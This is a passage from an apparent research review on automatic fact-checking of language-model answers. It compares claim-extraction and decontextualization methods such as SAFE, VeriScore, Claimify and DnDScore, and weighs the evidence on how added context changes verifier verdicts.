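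Rewriting can also make the same detail count more than once. *TriQua* has an example about the footballer Ronaldo, who "played for Corinthians, where he won the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil". Splitting this into atomic claims gives one about the club and one about each trophy, while splitting it into standalone claims may give only two, each saying that he won a trophy with Corinthians. If he had won both trophies with another club and never played for Corinthians, the text would contain a single mistake, but the atomic version would score two out of three and the standalone version zero.

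False additions are a more serious problem, because the verifier then judges a claim that is not in the text. In Wanner and colleagues' "influential 1930s director" example, the addition is wrong but the original claim is right. A correct addition can also distort the verdict. If an answer does not specify which Ann Jansson it is about, and a model fills in the right one from memory, the answer gets credit for a distinction it did not make.

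Separate rewriting steps also take time and money. Song and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAFE's pipeline took 35 minutes to process 100 claims sequentially with GPT-4. The fixed wording of its revision and relevance prompts alone cost about $1.70. Molecular Facts adds two model calls per claim, and Claimify needs at least three per sentence that passes all its stages. VeriScore's extractor needs only one call per sentence.

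### Standing alone or staying close to the source

*TriQua* compares VeriScore's extractor with a new one that attaches dates and conditions to each claim as separate parts. Qwen3.5 ran both extractors on 200 GPT-4 answers to questions from LongFact, which covers many subjects, and then judged the extracted claims. It rated more of VeriScore's claims as standalone (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua's) but fewer as entailed by the source (97.0%, against 98.5%). By that judgment, about 320 of VeriScore's 10,686 claims did not follow from the text, compared with about 150 of TriQua's 10,032.

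A second judge from another developer, GLM-5, was stricter but ranked the two methods the same way on both measures. Manual inspection suggested that the difference arose because VeriScore sometimes added information with no basis in the source text. On biographies, the two methods had nearly equal entailment rates, all above 99%. The extra errors therefore seem to arise in more abstract and varied text, where a model has more freedom in what it adds to a claim.

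The differences are only a few percentage points, and the two judges agreed only moderately on individual claims. The methods also differ in format, so the amount of added context may not fully explain the differences. Adding less context also does not always keep a claim closer to its source. RefChecker, a method that reduces claims to a subject, relation and object, did worse than both on LongFact, with 92.9% of its claims entailed and 91.3% standalone.

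### Is a separate rewriting step worth its cost?

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaStfact* that extracting claims sentence by sentence and then revising them is slow and harms the later steps. By their count, an answer with $N$ sentences, $M$ claims and $q$ searches per claim takes $N+(3+q)M$ model calls with SAFE and $N+M$ with VeriScore. For 20 sentences, 40 claims and five searches per claim, SAFE needs 340 calls and VeriScore needs 60. FaStfact reads $w$ sentences at a time and checks only a fraction $p$ of the claims against evidence, so it needs $N/w+pM$ calls. If it read the whole 20-sentence answer at once and half the claims needed evidence, it would make 21 calls.

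Their second complaint is about quality. An extractor that reads one sentence at a time can't tell when another sentence has already made the same claim, and it misses claims that are spread over several sentences. They judged 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE produced for one 19-sentence answer to be faulty. One of these, "There are two types of knowledge", was still vague after the revision step. But this was only one answer, and many of the faults came from splitting sentences too finely. More usefully, they also varied how much text their own extractor read at once. The number of claims came closest to the human count when it read at least 28 sentences at a time.

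FaStfact's average score was 0.780, close to the human reference of 0.792, while VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. It used about 5,600 tokens per answer, against 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. The averages make FaStfact look more accurate than it is, because it scored biographies about 0.16 too high and answers from another benchmark, HelloBench, about 0.11 too low, and these errors partly cancelled out. Annotators also produced the human reference by correcting FaStfact's own claims and verdicts, which probably favours it. FaStfact reads whole web pages where the other two read short search snippets, so the scores don't isolate the effect of its claim extraction.

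FaStfact still requires claims that can be understood alone, but it includes this requirement in the call that extracts them. Wan and colleagues therefore have a good case against a separate revision step, but not against rewriting itself.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* gives some support for combining the steps. It describes a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that finds the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrites it, notes relations such as cause or attribution, and splits it, all in one call. Training penalized the model for additions that had no basis in the text. Verdicts based on the model's claims had an average macro-F1 of 71.8 across six test settings, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 for FActScore's. The same four-step prompt without the training scored 69.2, slightly below VeriScore's, so the training seems to have mattered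 more than the order of the steps.

### A test on research claims

Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, tested more directly how rewriting affects verdicts. GPT-4 extracted 7,033 claims from 597 papers on language processing, and wrote some of the claims to contradict the paper. It then rewrote 3,615 of them with prompts adapted from Gunjal and Durrett's, using each paper's title and abstract as context. Four models judged both versions of these claims, with six combinations of supporting material.

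When the models were given only the claim, rewriting improved the accuracy of all four by 0.7 to 5.2 percentage points. The gain in macro-F1 was smaller, with three of the four models improving by less than 1.5 points. When the models were also given passages retrieved from the paper as evidence, accuracy rose for three models and fell for one. Accuracy rose in only 17 of the 24 pairings of model and input, although Maab and Yamagishi describe the improvement as consistent.

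In further tests, rewriting the claims had opposite effects on two versions of Google's Gemma 3. When given only the claim, the 27-billion-parameter version improved from 71.2% accuracy on the original claims to 74.1% on the rewritten ones, while the 4-billion-parameter version fell from 67.3% to 53.4%, close to random guessing. The smaller version's accuracy also fell, from 71.7% to 57.0%, when it was given the title, abstract, keywords and evidence as well.

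Each rewritten claim also came with extra text that named its subject and the kind of detail used to remove ambiguity. One rewrite replaced the problem of "collecting paired sentences" with a slightly different one, "collecting large error corpora". Most importantly, the rewriting model was given the abstract, and the abstracts contained evidence for more than 60% of the claims, so some of the improvement with the claim alone may have come from evidence that the rewriting added to the claim.

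## How often missing context changes the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that researchers should judge an extracted claim by the verdict a fact-checker reaches on it rather than by its wording. In their view, missing context matters only if adding it would change that verdict. Their test therefore checks each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the available context written in.

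Added context can change the outcome in two ways. It may lead the search to different evidence, or the same evidence may support the short claim but not the fuller one.

### Does the claim make sense alone?

The more common method is to ask a person, or now often a model, whether a claim makes sense on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson object that such judgments are subjective, hard to make consistently, and a poor guide to whether a fact-checker can use the claim. Rashkin and colleagues provide some support for the point about consistency, since their annotators often disagreed with experts about whether a summary was interpretable.

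The two methods can disagree in either direction. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense alone but can still get the wrong verdict. The claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount looks incomplete but is safe to check without more context.

Judging claims by their wording is still common in 2026, and *TriQua* grades extractors this way. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to find unresolved references such as "the method" or "Figure 1". Claims from two of the extractors it compares, Fenice and Gemma, scored only 0.36 and 0.33 on this measure. These scores don't measure how many verdicts the missing references would change.

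There is still a case for the older method. People as well as programs read these claims, and a verdict on what "the court" did is of little use to someone who doesn't know which court it was. A test based on verdicts also depends on the fact-checker, since a vague claim does less harm when all the evidence comes from one chosen article than when it comes from the open web. Metropolitansky and Larson accept this dependence because they want to know whether a claim works in a particular system.

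### Checking the claim twice

In the test, a model first writes the fullest version of the claim, $c_{\max}$, from the user's question, the source sentence and the five sentences before it. The prompt instructs the model to consider what someone reading the claim $c$ without context would want to know, and to add any answers the text clearly gives. In one of the prompt's examples, "The court's decision" becomes "The Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade in January 1973".

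This step resembles the method that Metropolitansky and Larson criticize, since the model still has to imagine a puzzled reader. They reply that adding as much context as possible takes less judgment than deciding when a claim has enough. They also suggest repeating the test with several full versions of the claim, because there is rarely a single correct one.

The fullest version must entail the original claim, so it can add detail but cannot change what the claim says. In the Weiss example, "Weiss had 40 employees" can become "The instrument maker Weiss had 40 employees in 2004". But "Weiss has 40 employees" has no valid fuller version, because a staff figure for 2004 does not imply anything about today.

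The program then searches for evidence for each version separately, which gives two sets, $E_c$ and $E_{\max}$. A verifier checks whether each set supports its own version. If $E_c$ supports the short claim, the verifier also checks whether $E_c$ supports the fullest version. Otherwise it skips this check, because any evidence for the fullest version would also support the short claim.

There are seven possible outcomes. Metropolitansky and Larson only number them, so the names below are shorthand.

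| Outcome | Does $E_c$ support $c$? | Does $E_{\max}$ support $c_{\max}$? | Does $E_c$ support $c_{\max}$? | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing to add ($c=c_{\max}$) | – | – | – | Yes |
| 2. Shared support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Separate support | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Failed search | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Support lost | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6. Support gained | No | Yes | – | No |
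| 7. No support | No | No | – | Yes |

"Nothing to add" is desirable because the extractor left out no available context. With "shared support" and "no support", the omission did no harm because both versions get the same verdict. "Failed search" is less obviously desirable because the two searches lead to different verdicts. But the short claim was the better one to search with, since the evidence found with it also supports the fullest version.

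Added context can change the verdict on John Smith's claim. The fullest version of the claim adds that he was speaking on Jane Doe's podcast about electric vehicles. A search for the short version may find only his opposition to other regulation, which leaves the claim unsupported. If a search for the fullest version finds the episode, the outcome is "support gained", and the extractor should have kept the context.

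In the other example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" finds John Miller, who designs buildings. The full sentence mentions Donald Trump's immigration policies, and a search for it finds Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. Both versions are supported, so the verdict stays the same, but the evidence is about different men. Metropolitansky and Larson call it highly problematic for a fact-checker to cite the building architect as its reason, and they count such "separate support" as undesirable.

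"Separate support" can occur even when neither page is about the wrong person or firm. Suppose an undated company history says the instrument maker has a staff of 40, and another page about the same firm gives that figure for 2004. The first page supports only the short claim and the second supports both, so the outcome is again "separate support".

### About one verdict in eight

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the test on claims from BingCheck, the set of Microsoft Copilot answers they used for their other tests. Copilot wrote the answers from web search results, so evidence for many of the claims should exist online. GPT-4o extracted the claims with four methods: Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE's extraction steps, and DnD, Wanner and colleagues' method of splitting and rewriting in one step. GPT-4o also wrote the fullest versions of the claims and gave the verdicts.

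They used two search set-ups, both returning short text snippets. With Google, the model wrote five queries per claim, refining them as it went, and kept the top three results for each query. With Bing, it wrote one query per claim and kept the top three results. The verifier used SAFE's prompt, and a claim with no search results counted as unsupported.

Before the test, they removed claims that did not follow from their source sentence, were not complete statements, or came from sentences with nothing factual to check. This left 49,791 of 73,229 claims. The filter kept 96% of VeriScore's claims and 91% of Claimify's, but only 62% of SAFE's and 56% of DnD's.

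The column for changed verdicts below is the sum of "support lost" and "support gained". In cells with two figures, the first is for Google and the second for Bing.

| Method | Nothing to add | Desirable outcomes | Verdict changed | Separate support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 16.3% | 80.6% / 80.5% | 11.5% / 12.5% | 7.9% / 7.0% |
| VeriScore | 13.2% | 78.3% / 79.3% | 11.9% / 12.6% | 9.8% / 8.1% |
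| SAFE | 10.4% | 78.2% / 78.7% | 12.5% / 13.0% | 9.2% / 8.4% |
| DnD | 12.9% | 78.4% / 78.6% | 13.0% / 13.5% | 8.6% / 7.9% |

For all four methods, 78% to 81% of outcomes were desirable, and the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. That is about five changed verdicts in an answer with 40 claims. The model found missing context for 84% to 90% of claims, so most of the missing context did not change the verdict. This is good evidence for Metropolitansky and Larson's main point that a claim can be incomplete and still be fit to check.

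The four methods performed similarly on this test. Claimify had a significantly higher share of desirable outcomes than the others, except VeriScore with Bing, but its lead was at most 2.4 percentage points. On changed verdicts alone, it was at most 1.5 points better. The significance tests treat every claim as independent, although thousands of claims come from the same few hundred answers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Removing Claimify's disambiguation stage, which is meant to settle unclear references, did not significantly change its share of desirable outcomes (80.9% without it, 80.5% with it).

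With two other models, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, the desirable share ranged from 73.8% to 81.6%. With Mistral Large, it was about five percentage points lower for SAFE and DnD than for VeriScore and Claimify, so the choice of method may matter more with some models than with GPT-4o.

All four methods already prompt the model to write claims that stand alone, so the changed verdicts come from context that was still missing after rewriting. Bare claims such as "He is a producer" would presumably do worse on the open web, but none of the tested methods leaves claims in that form.

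### The fuller claim is harder to support

A fuller claim contains more details, and the evidence has to support each of them. Because SAFE's original prompt handled claims with several parts poorly, Metropolitansky and Larson added an explicit rule that a statement fails if any part of it lacks support. The change is reasonable, but it makes the fullest version of a claim more likely to fail.

"Support lost" was more common (6.5% to 8.2% of claims) than "support gained" (4.4% to 5.9%) for every method and both search set-ups. The "failed search" cases, another 5.3% to 6.5%, also went from supported to unsupported when each version was judged on its own evidence. Including these, 17% to 20% of claims got different verdicts from the two complete checks. If a fact-checker had used the fullest versions throughout, the share of supported claims would have been 7 to 10 percentage points lower.

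Some of the lost support may come from added details that no checker needs. Gunjal and Durrett found such details even with prompts that weren't designed to produce the fullest possible version. Other additions are necessary, such as "In the US" in their claim about the April 15 tax deadline. When the fullest version loses support, the test does not show which kind of addition caused the loss.

In a few cases, the fullest version also contains information from outside the text. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 outputs of this step and accepted 76. In three of the other four, the model had added something from its own knowledge. For example, it expanded "EVSE" to "Electric Vehicle Supply Equipment", a name that appeared in neither the question nor the context. This 5% error rate is low, but not negligible when only about 12% of verdicts changed.

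### Verdicts that change by themselves

A verdict can also change when the claim and evidence stay the same. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* sent a model the same 293 requests in two separate runs, and the verdict changed for 20 of them (7%). In another pair of runs, 32 verdicts changed (11%), although the settings were meant to make the output repeatable. Other pairs of runs matched exactly. The model was much smaller than GPT-4o and could choose between up to four verdicts, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from Metropolitansky and Larson's. But they show why the test needs a control that checks the same claim twice.

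Rewording a claim can also change the verdict. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked a model to reword claims from scientific papers without changing their meaning, for example to make them more fluent or more cautious. Eleven open models then judged both versions against a table or figure. In most cases, fewer than 15% of verdicts changed, and accuracy barely changed for most models. Some of the changed verdicts may have been justified, because human reviewers thought that 18% of a sample of the rewrites had altered the meaning. The reviewers often disagreed about which ones, so even people find it hard to tell a change of style from a change of content.

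Random variation alone cannot explain Metropolitansky and Larson's results. It should move about as many verdicts from supported to unsupported as the other way, but the fullest versions lost support two to three times as often as they gained it, counting the failed searches. Random variation could still account for many of the "support gained" cases, where added context makes a claim supported, as in the John Smith example. If 7% to 11% of verdicts changed at random, roughly half of those changes would be gains, which is close to the 4.4% to 5.9% observed.

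Repeating each check would help distinguish the effect of context from random variation in verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of human and model reasoning in scientific fact-checking, runs every input three times and reports how often all three verdicts agree. Researchers could use the same procedure and count a changed verdict only when each version of a claim gets the same verdict in all three runs.

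Live search adds further variation. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which examines the citations of chatbots with built-in search, notes that the sources returned for a query depend on the state of the search index at the time. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, the desirable shares with Google and Bing were no more than one point apart. This suggests that the overall rate depends little on which of the two is used, but it doesn't show that the same claims changed verdict with both.

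### A changed verdict may not be a correction

The test also doesn't detect some of the harm from lost context. The filter removed claims that distort their source, such as "Weiss has 40 employees" or a forecast without the words "according to CNN". Missing context from more than five sentences back isn't detected either, unless the user's question supplies it. A claim can also pass with "nothing to add" when the whole text lacks a crucial detail. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the sentence "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which can't be checked properly without a date, but if the answer never gives a date, the fullest version of the claim won't have one either.

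The verifier checks only whether the evidence supports a claim, so contradicted claims and claims with no evidence both count as unsupported. If the search finds nothing on the short claim but finds a page that contradicts the fullest version, the outcome is "no support", which counts as desirable even though the added context exposed an error.

Most importantly, nobody labelled the claims as true or false. When the fullest version of a claim gains support, the context may have corrected a mistake, or the verifier may have accepted a weak match. A loss of support may mean that the context exposed a false statement or that the search missed a minor detail. Two matching verdicts can also both be wrong. The test therefore measures how sensitive a fact-checker is to missing context. To learn whether context made it more accurate, researchers would need correct labels for at least the claims whose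 verdicts changed.

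## Giving the verifier both the claim and its source sentence

In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, claims often lost support when details were added, because the evidence had to confirm each addition. Wanner and colleagues' method, DnDScore, avoids this by giving the verifier a short claim to judge and a separate, longer version that shows how to interpret it. A wrong or unconfirmed detail in the longer version should then not count against the claim.

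### How DnDScore works

The first step, DnD (decontextualization and decomposition), needs one model call per sentence. GPT-4o mini reads a paragraph and the sentence to split, then lists the sentence's claims, explains which names or events need clarifying, and writes a standalone version of each claim. It may take claims only from the sentence and must use only the paragraph to write the standalone versions. From a sentence about the actor Liam Neeson, DnD produces the claim "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s" and the standalone version "Liam Neeson gained recognition in the mid-1990s".

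The standalone version doesn't have to be a perfect rewrite, because the verifier doesn't judge it. Some of the prompt's own examples are poor rewrites. One pairs the claim "Michael Collins was a test pilot" with a sentence about Collins's role in the Apollo 11 mission that mentions "test pilot" only in passing. A verifier judging that sentence would mainly check facts about the mission, but as context the sentence still identifies the right Michael Collins.

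Using an automatic measure, Wanner and colleagues found that the source sentences in their biographies entailed about 96% of DnD's claims. Metropolitansky and Larson found a lower share on chatbot answers.

In the second step, the verifier judges each claim. Its prompt is FActScore's with one field added:

| Part of the prompt | FActScore | DnDScore |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer "based on the given context" | Answer "based on the given reference document and context" |
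| Evidence | Passages from the reference document | The reference document |
| Context | None | The standalone version of the claim |
| Question | The claim, then "True or False?" | Whether the claim is true or false |

In DnDScore's prompt, "context" means the standalone version of the claim, not the evidence. But the instruction tells the model to base its answer on both the document and the context, so it doesn't rule out using the context as evidence.

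In an example from Wanner and colleagues, a false biography calls Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. The sentence yields three claims: that he was a director, that he was highly influential, and that he worked in 1930s cinema. The first two are true. If a program rewrites each claim to stand alone, it adds the decade to all three, and they all fail. If it rewrites the sentence before splitting it, it produces a fourth claim, that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. An earlier sentence already made that claim, and counting it again raises the score to three out of four. DnDScore is meant to keep the score at two out of three.

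In one case from the experiment, the claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera was "He began his wrestling career". The standalone version added that Guerrera was "also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui", which is a different wrestler's name. The verifier accepted the claim alone and rejected the standalone version. Given both, it accepted the claim.

The verifier was right to accept the claim, whether the false name came from the biography or from DnD. If the biography contained the name, the mistake should count only once, against a claim about the name. If DnD introduced it, the biography didn't make that mistake. This example is easy, though, because every wrestler has begun a wrestling career.

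Context can also show that a claim is false. Without context, the verifier accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor". It rejected the claim when the context showed that the sitcom was "The Matt Payne Show", in which Perry did not appear.

### What happened to the scores

Wanner and colleagues tested the method on biographies written by 12 language models, with the subject's Wikipedia article as the reference document. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaMA. They also tested the method on model-written answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its own reference document.

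The table shows the average share of claims the verifier accepted. The plain claims come from an older splitting method that leaves pronouns in place.

| What the verifier judges | Context | Biographies | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claims | None | 33.0% | 68.9% |
| Plain claims | Source sentence | 41.5% | 79.2% |
| Plain claims | Standalone version | 46.4% | 87.7% |
| Standalone versions of plain claims | None | 46.0% | 74.9% |
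| Claims split from a rewritten sentence | None | 44.6% | 71.5% |
| Claims split from a rewritten sentence | Rewritten sentence | 61.5% | 80.2% |
| DnD claims | None | 35.9% | 70.4% |
| DnD standalone versions | None | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| DnD claims | DnD standalone version | 51.6% | 90.8% |

Scores were higher with context than without it in every comparison. In the biographies, the source sentence alone added 8.5 percentage points, and DnD's standalone versions added 15.7.

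Adding context changed the verdict on 17.0% of DnD claims in the biographies. The verdict went from false to true for 16.5% of claims and from true to false for 0.5%. Biographies contained an average of 36 DnD claims, so this amounts to about six newly accepted claims per biography and about one newly rejected claim in every six biographies.

Judging the standalone version itself also changed the verdict from false to true for 16.3% of claims, but from true to false for 3.3%. Keeping the context separate therefore prevented most of the losses, as intended. About half of the gains from rewriting involved replacing a pronoun. The rest came from other additions or random variation.

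The 12 models rank in the same order whether the verifier judges plain claims alone, with the source sentence, or with the standalone version. Plain claims would therefore have been enough to choose the most factual model on this test.

### Better verdicts or a more lenient verifier?

The scores may have risen because the verifier had been rejecting true claims when it couldn't tell whom they were about. But the standalone version also repeats the claim, so a verifier that treats that version as fact will answer "true" whatever the reference document contains. Niwa and colleagues found that small models are prone to this error, and this verifier was a small model that hadn't been told to avoid it.

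The claims split from rewritten sentences are a useful check because most already contain the names they need, as in "Liam Neeson had a starring role in Schindler's List". In the biographies, these claims still gained the most from context, rising from 44.6% to 61.5%, which unclear pronouns can't easily explain. Splitting a sentence can drop a date or a condition, so context may have helped some of these claims, but it should have helped claims about an unnamed "he" more. Duplicates don't explain the rise either, since it was slightly larger after a program removed them (40.9% to 59.2%).

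The answers to Reddit questions show the opposite pattern, with claims from rewritten sentences gaining the least, at 8.7 points, and DnD claims gaining 20.4. We would expect this if context supplies missing references, so leniency is probably not the whole explanation.

The scores for individual models give more reason to suspect leniency. The table shows five of the 12, all for biographies.

| Model | Plain claims | With source sentence as context | With standalone version as context | Standalone versions alone |
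|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1% | 57.8% | 62.6% | 71.8% |
| ChatGPT | 48.2% | 53.8% | 58.9% | 66.6% |
| InstructGPT | 40.1% | 47.8% | 53.9% | 57.0% |
| Dolly 12B | 16.5% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 22.3% |
| StableLM 7B | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.3% | 17.8% |

If context helps the verifier accept true claims it would otherwise reject, the most accurate models should gain the most, because more of their claims are true. Rewriting fits this pattern, with GPT-4 gaining 20.7 points and StableLM only 4.0. But with the source sentence as separate context, GPT-4 gains 6.7 points and StableLM 8.2, and with the standalone version as context, both gain 11.5. It seems more likely that separate context makes the verifier accept extra claims whether or not they are true. However, the figures are only net changes, and weaker models may write sentences that depend more on their context.

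The verifiers may also have differed in more than context. For FActScore, Wanner and colleagues combined LLaMA with a second model, NPM, which in Min and colleagues' design can change a verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" but not the reverse. They mention only LLaMA for DnDScore. If the DnDScore runs, which included context, did not use NPM, that alone would have raised their scores.

One of the paper's successful examples also shows that the verifier could miss a false detail. The verifier rejected the claim "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" without context and correctly accepted it with context. But the standalone version of the claim described Daniel as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, when he is Carl Philip's brother-in-law. The verifier also accepted this version when judging it directly.

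### The comparison with human labels

The paper's 2025 version, published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, includes a small comparison with human labels. Wanner and colleagues took 100 claims from answers to Reddit questions. For each, FActScore had accepted either the plain claim or its standalone version, but not both. An annotator read the question, the answer, both versions and the reference document, without seeing the automatic verdicts.

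The annotator agreed with FActScore's verdict on the plain claim in 16% of cases and on the standalone version in 77%. The annotator agreed with DnDScore in 76% of cases. The annotator also judged that 54% of the plain claims had enough information to check, compared with 88% of the standalone versions.

This is the paper's best evidence that context corrects verdicts. When added context reversed FActScore's verdict on a claim, the new verdict was usually right. But DnDScore did no better than simple rewriting on these claims, so the comparison doesn't show that a separate context field improves accuracy. The sample also contains only disputed cases, so the low figure for plain claims is weak evidence about plain claims in general.

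The labelled sample also leaves out the claims for which leniency is the greatest concern, those that failed both as plain claims and as standalone versions but passed with separate context. On the answers to Reddit questions, DnDScore accepted 90.8% of claims, while FActScore accepted 77.9% of the standalone versions. At least 12.9% of claims therefore passed with separate context although their standalone versions failed. Some of these had also passed as plain claims, as in the wrestler example, and could have been in the sample. Wanner and colleagues report this pattern in 3% of cases. If that rate holds here, about a tenth of all claims passed only with separate context.

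Wanner and colleagues describe the wrestler pattern as the only case in which DnDScore may introduce an error. That seems too narrow, because it is also an error if a false claim fails in both forms and then passes with context. Another reason the score of 90.8% is surprising is that some reference documents in this data set were chosen at random, and a random document should support few claims. The score would be plausible only if such documents were rare.

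### Systems that come close to changing SAFE's rating step

Wanner and colleagues always gave the verifier a reference document chosen in advance. They expect context to matter more when a search can return the wrong document, but they did not test this. SAFE would be a natural system to test it on, since its verifier receives only the revised claim and the search results. No published system seems to add the source sentence to SAFE's rating step and leave the rest unchanged, but several are similar.

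*ElementCheck* gives its verifier the source sentence, the parts of it to check and the evidence in separate fields. A later step turns any unverified parts into a new claim. For example, if Einstein's birthplace and birth year are still unverified, the new claim is "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany in 1879", without the source sentence's mention of the Nobel Prize. In another example, both the source sentence and the new claim begin with "The company". The source sentence doesn't identify the company, so a verifier would also need the preceding text.

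*VeriFastScore* (2025) uses a single model that reads the whole response while extracting and judging claims. But its training labels come from VeriScore, whose verifier receives no context. The model therefore learned to reproduce verdicts reached without the response, which may limit how much it uses the response when judging.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people can supervise AI systems, adapts SAFE to questions with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet breaks each question into smaller ones and answers them, and SAFE checks those answers. Claude then uses the original question and SAFE's results to make the final decision. By then, SAFE has rated each claim without the original question, possibly against the wrong page.

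### Converting SAFE

A conversion based on DnDScore would change how SAFE stores, searches for, judges and counts claims. Nobody seems to have tested these changes together. The Weiss example shows what each change would do. Its two sentences were "Anna and Clara Weiss founded the instrument maker Weiss in 1998. She left in 2004, when it had 40 employees."

The extractor should keep a link from each claim to its sentence, the preceding text and the user's question. SAFE's revision step replaces the original claim with a rewritten one, and *VeriFact* (2025) reports that the rewrite can fail to preserve the meaning. With a link, the extractor can store "She left in 2004" and "It had 40 employees" as they are. The source sentence names neither the founder nor the firm, so the stored context must also include the first sentence.

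The program should then use that context to write its search queries. "It had 40 employees" is useless as a query, but "instrument maker Weiss employees 2004" could find the right page. For the other claim, the program can search for "instrument maker Weiss founder left 2004" without choosing between Anna and Clara. A mistake in resolving a reference might still spoil the search, but it wouldn't change the claim that the verifier judges.

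Better queries don't guarantee good evidence. In a case from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE accepted the claim that the film "City of God" had 50 Academy Award nominations after its searches returned repetitive and misleading snippets. The claim already named the film, so more context would not have helped.

At the rating step, the claim, context and evidence should go into separate fields. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, do this by sending the claim, its speaker and date, and the evidence passages as a structured data object. For the staff figure, the fields would be:

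| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | It had 40 employees |
| Context | The user's question and both sentences of the answer |
| Evidence | One page saying that Clara left in 2004, when Weiss had 40 employees, and another saying that Weiss has 300 now |

The verifier should use the context to interpret the claim, then look for support only in the evidence. "It" refers to the firm and the time is 2004, so the first page supports the claim. The figure of 300 doesn't contradict the claim because it comes from another year. Pavlíček and colleagues' prompt includes the rule that a measurement from another year does not by itself refute a claim. If the founding year in the first sentence were wrong, the staff figure would still pass, and the error would count against the founding claim.

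"She left in 2004" should get no verdict, even though the evidence mentions Clara, because the context doesn't show which founder left. SAFE would need an extra label for such claims.

Judging only the claim becomes harder when part of its meaning is in the context. Suppose the evidence showed that Weiss had 40 employees in 2009 but not in 2004. "It had 40 employees" would be true of 2009, but the original sentence would be false. The verifier therefore has to treat the year as part of the claim while ignoring incidental details such as the wrestler's false name. DnDScore's prompt gives no guidance on which details to treat as part of the claim. One solution would be to have the model write out its interpretation of the claim before it sees the evidence, much as Rashkin and colleagues' annotators judged whether a text was clear before they saw the document.

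Finally, the program should remove duplicate claims before calculating the score. In the Weiss example, rewriting the second sentence to say who founded the firm and then splitting it would produce the founding claim twice. Wanner and colleagues used a tool called CORE, which selects claims that are informative and distinct from one another. It cut the average number of plain claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, though some repetition remained, such as several claims that Dr. Dre was a rapper. The program also has to compare the claims' contexts, because "She left in 2004" may refer to different people in different parts of an answer.

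The extra cost should be small. DnDScore used about 89,000 input tokens per biography, most of them evidence. This was 14% more than FActScore used and added less than a cent. SAFE could also save a call per claim by extracting each claim and its standalone version together instead of revising claims one at a time.

### Keeping the context from becoming evidence

Putting inputs in separate fields doesn't stop a model from treating an answer as evidence for its own claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a prompt for checking medical answers against quotations from clinical guidelines. The judge receives the user's question, a claim from the answer and the quotations cited for that claim. One rule in the prompt is "The QUESTION is CONTEXT, NEVER EVIDENCE". The judge may use the question to identify which patient the claim concerns, and it should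 not mark the claim down for omitting a condition already given in the question.

One of their examples is a claim that "she" should receive advice about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The question can show who "she" is, but the starting date needs evidence. The quotation gives only the dose and the purpose, so the judge rated the claim as partly supported.

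The prompt also requires the judge to copy the words from the quotation that support the claim, or report that it found none. If the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. A converted SAFE could use both rules, and a string comparison could confirm that the copied words come from the evidence field.

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with two human annotators on 70 claims. It agreed with one on 91.4% of them and with the other on 88.6%. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported, and the judge was stricter in every disagreement. This is encouraging, because a judge that used the question as evidence should tend to be too lenient. But both annotators co-wrote the paper, and with only 30 such claims, a false acceptance rate of nearly 10% could have gone unnoticed. The question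 is also less risky as context than the source sentence, because it usually doesn't repeat the claim. Zhang and colleagues did not test the judge without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

In a more direct test, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the evidence passages for 300 claims with passages written for other claims. A verifier with 9 billion parameters still labeled 43 of the claims supported, refuted or conflicting, and one with 27 billion did so for 21. Some of these verdicts may have been justified, because a passage written for one claim can also bear on another.

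The same test would show whether a converted SAFE had become too lenient. In the Weiss example, a researcher could replace both pages with pages about an unrelated company. If the verifier still accepted "It had 40 employees", it must have relied on the answer itself or the model's memory. Repeating the test without the context field would help show which.

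## Verifiers trained to read the preceding sentences

DnDScore gives context to a general-purpose model and uses a prompt to explain what the context is for. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier to use context, by fine-tuning a small open model to judge each sentence of a response while reading all the sentences before it.

ContextCheck tests whether a response is faithful to a given document and does no web search, so it can't detect errors the response copied from that document.

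In Yin and colleagues' main example, the first sentence of a response names two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and the second recommends "the former" to photographers. The third is "Its body is made of titanium." The document lists a titanium body for the Stellar Pro and an aluminium one for the Orbit Lite, so the third sentence is faithful only if "Its" refers to the Stellar Pro. The verifier needs both earlier sentences to determine this, because "Its" refers to "the former", which refers to the first phone named.

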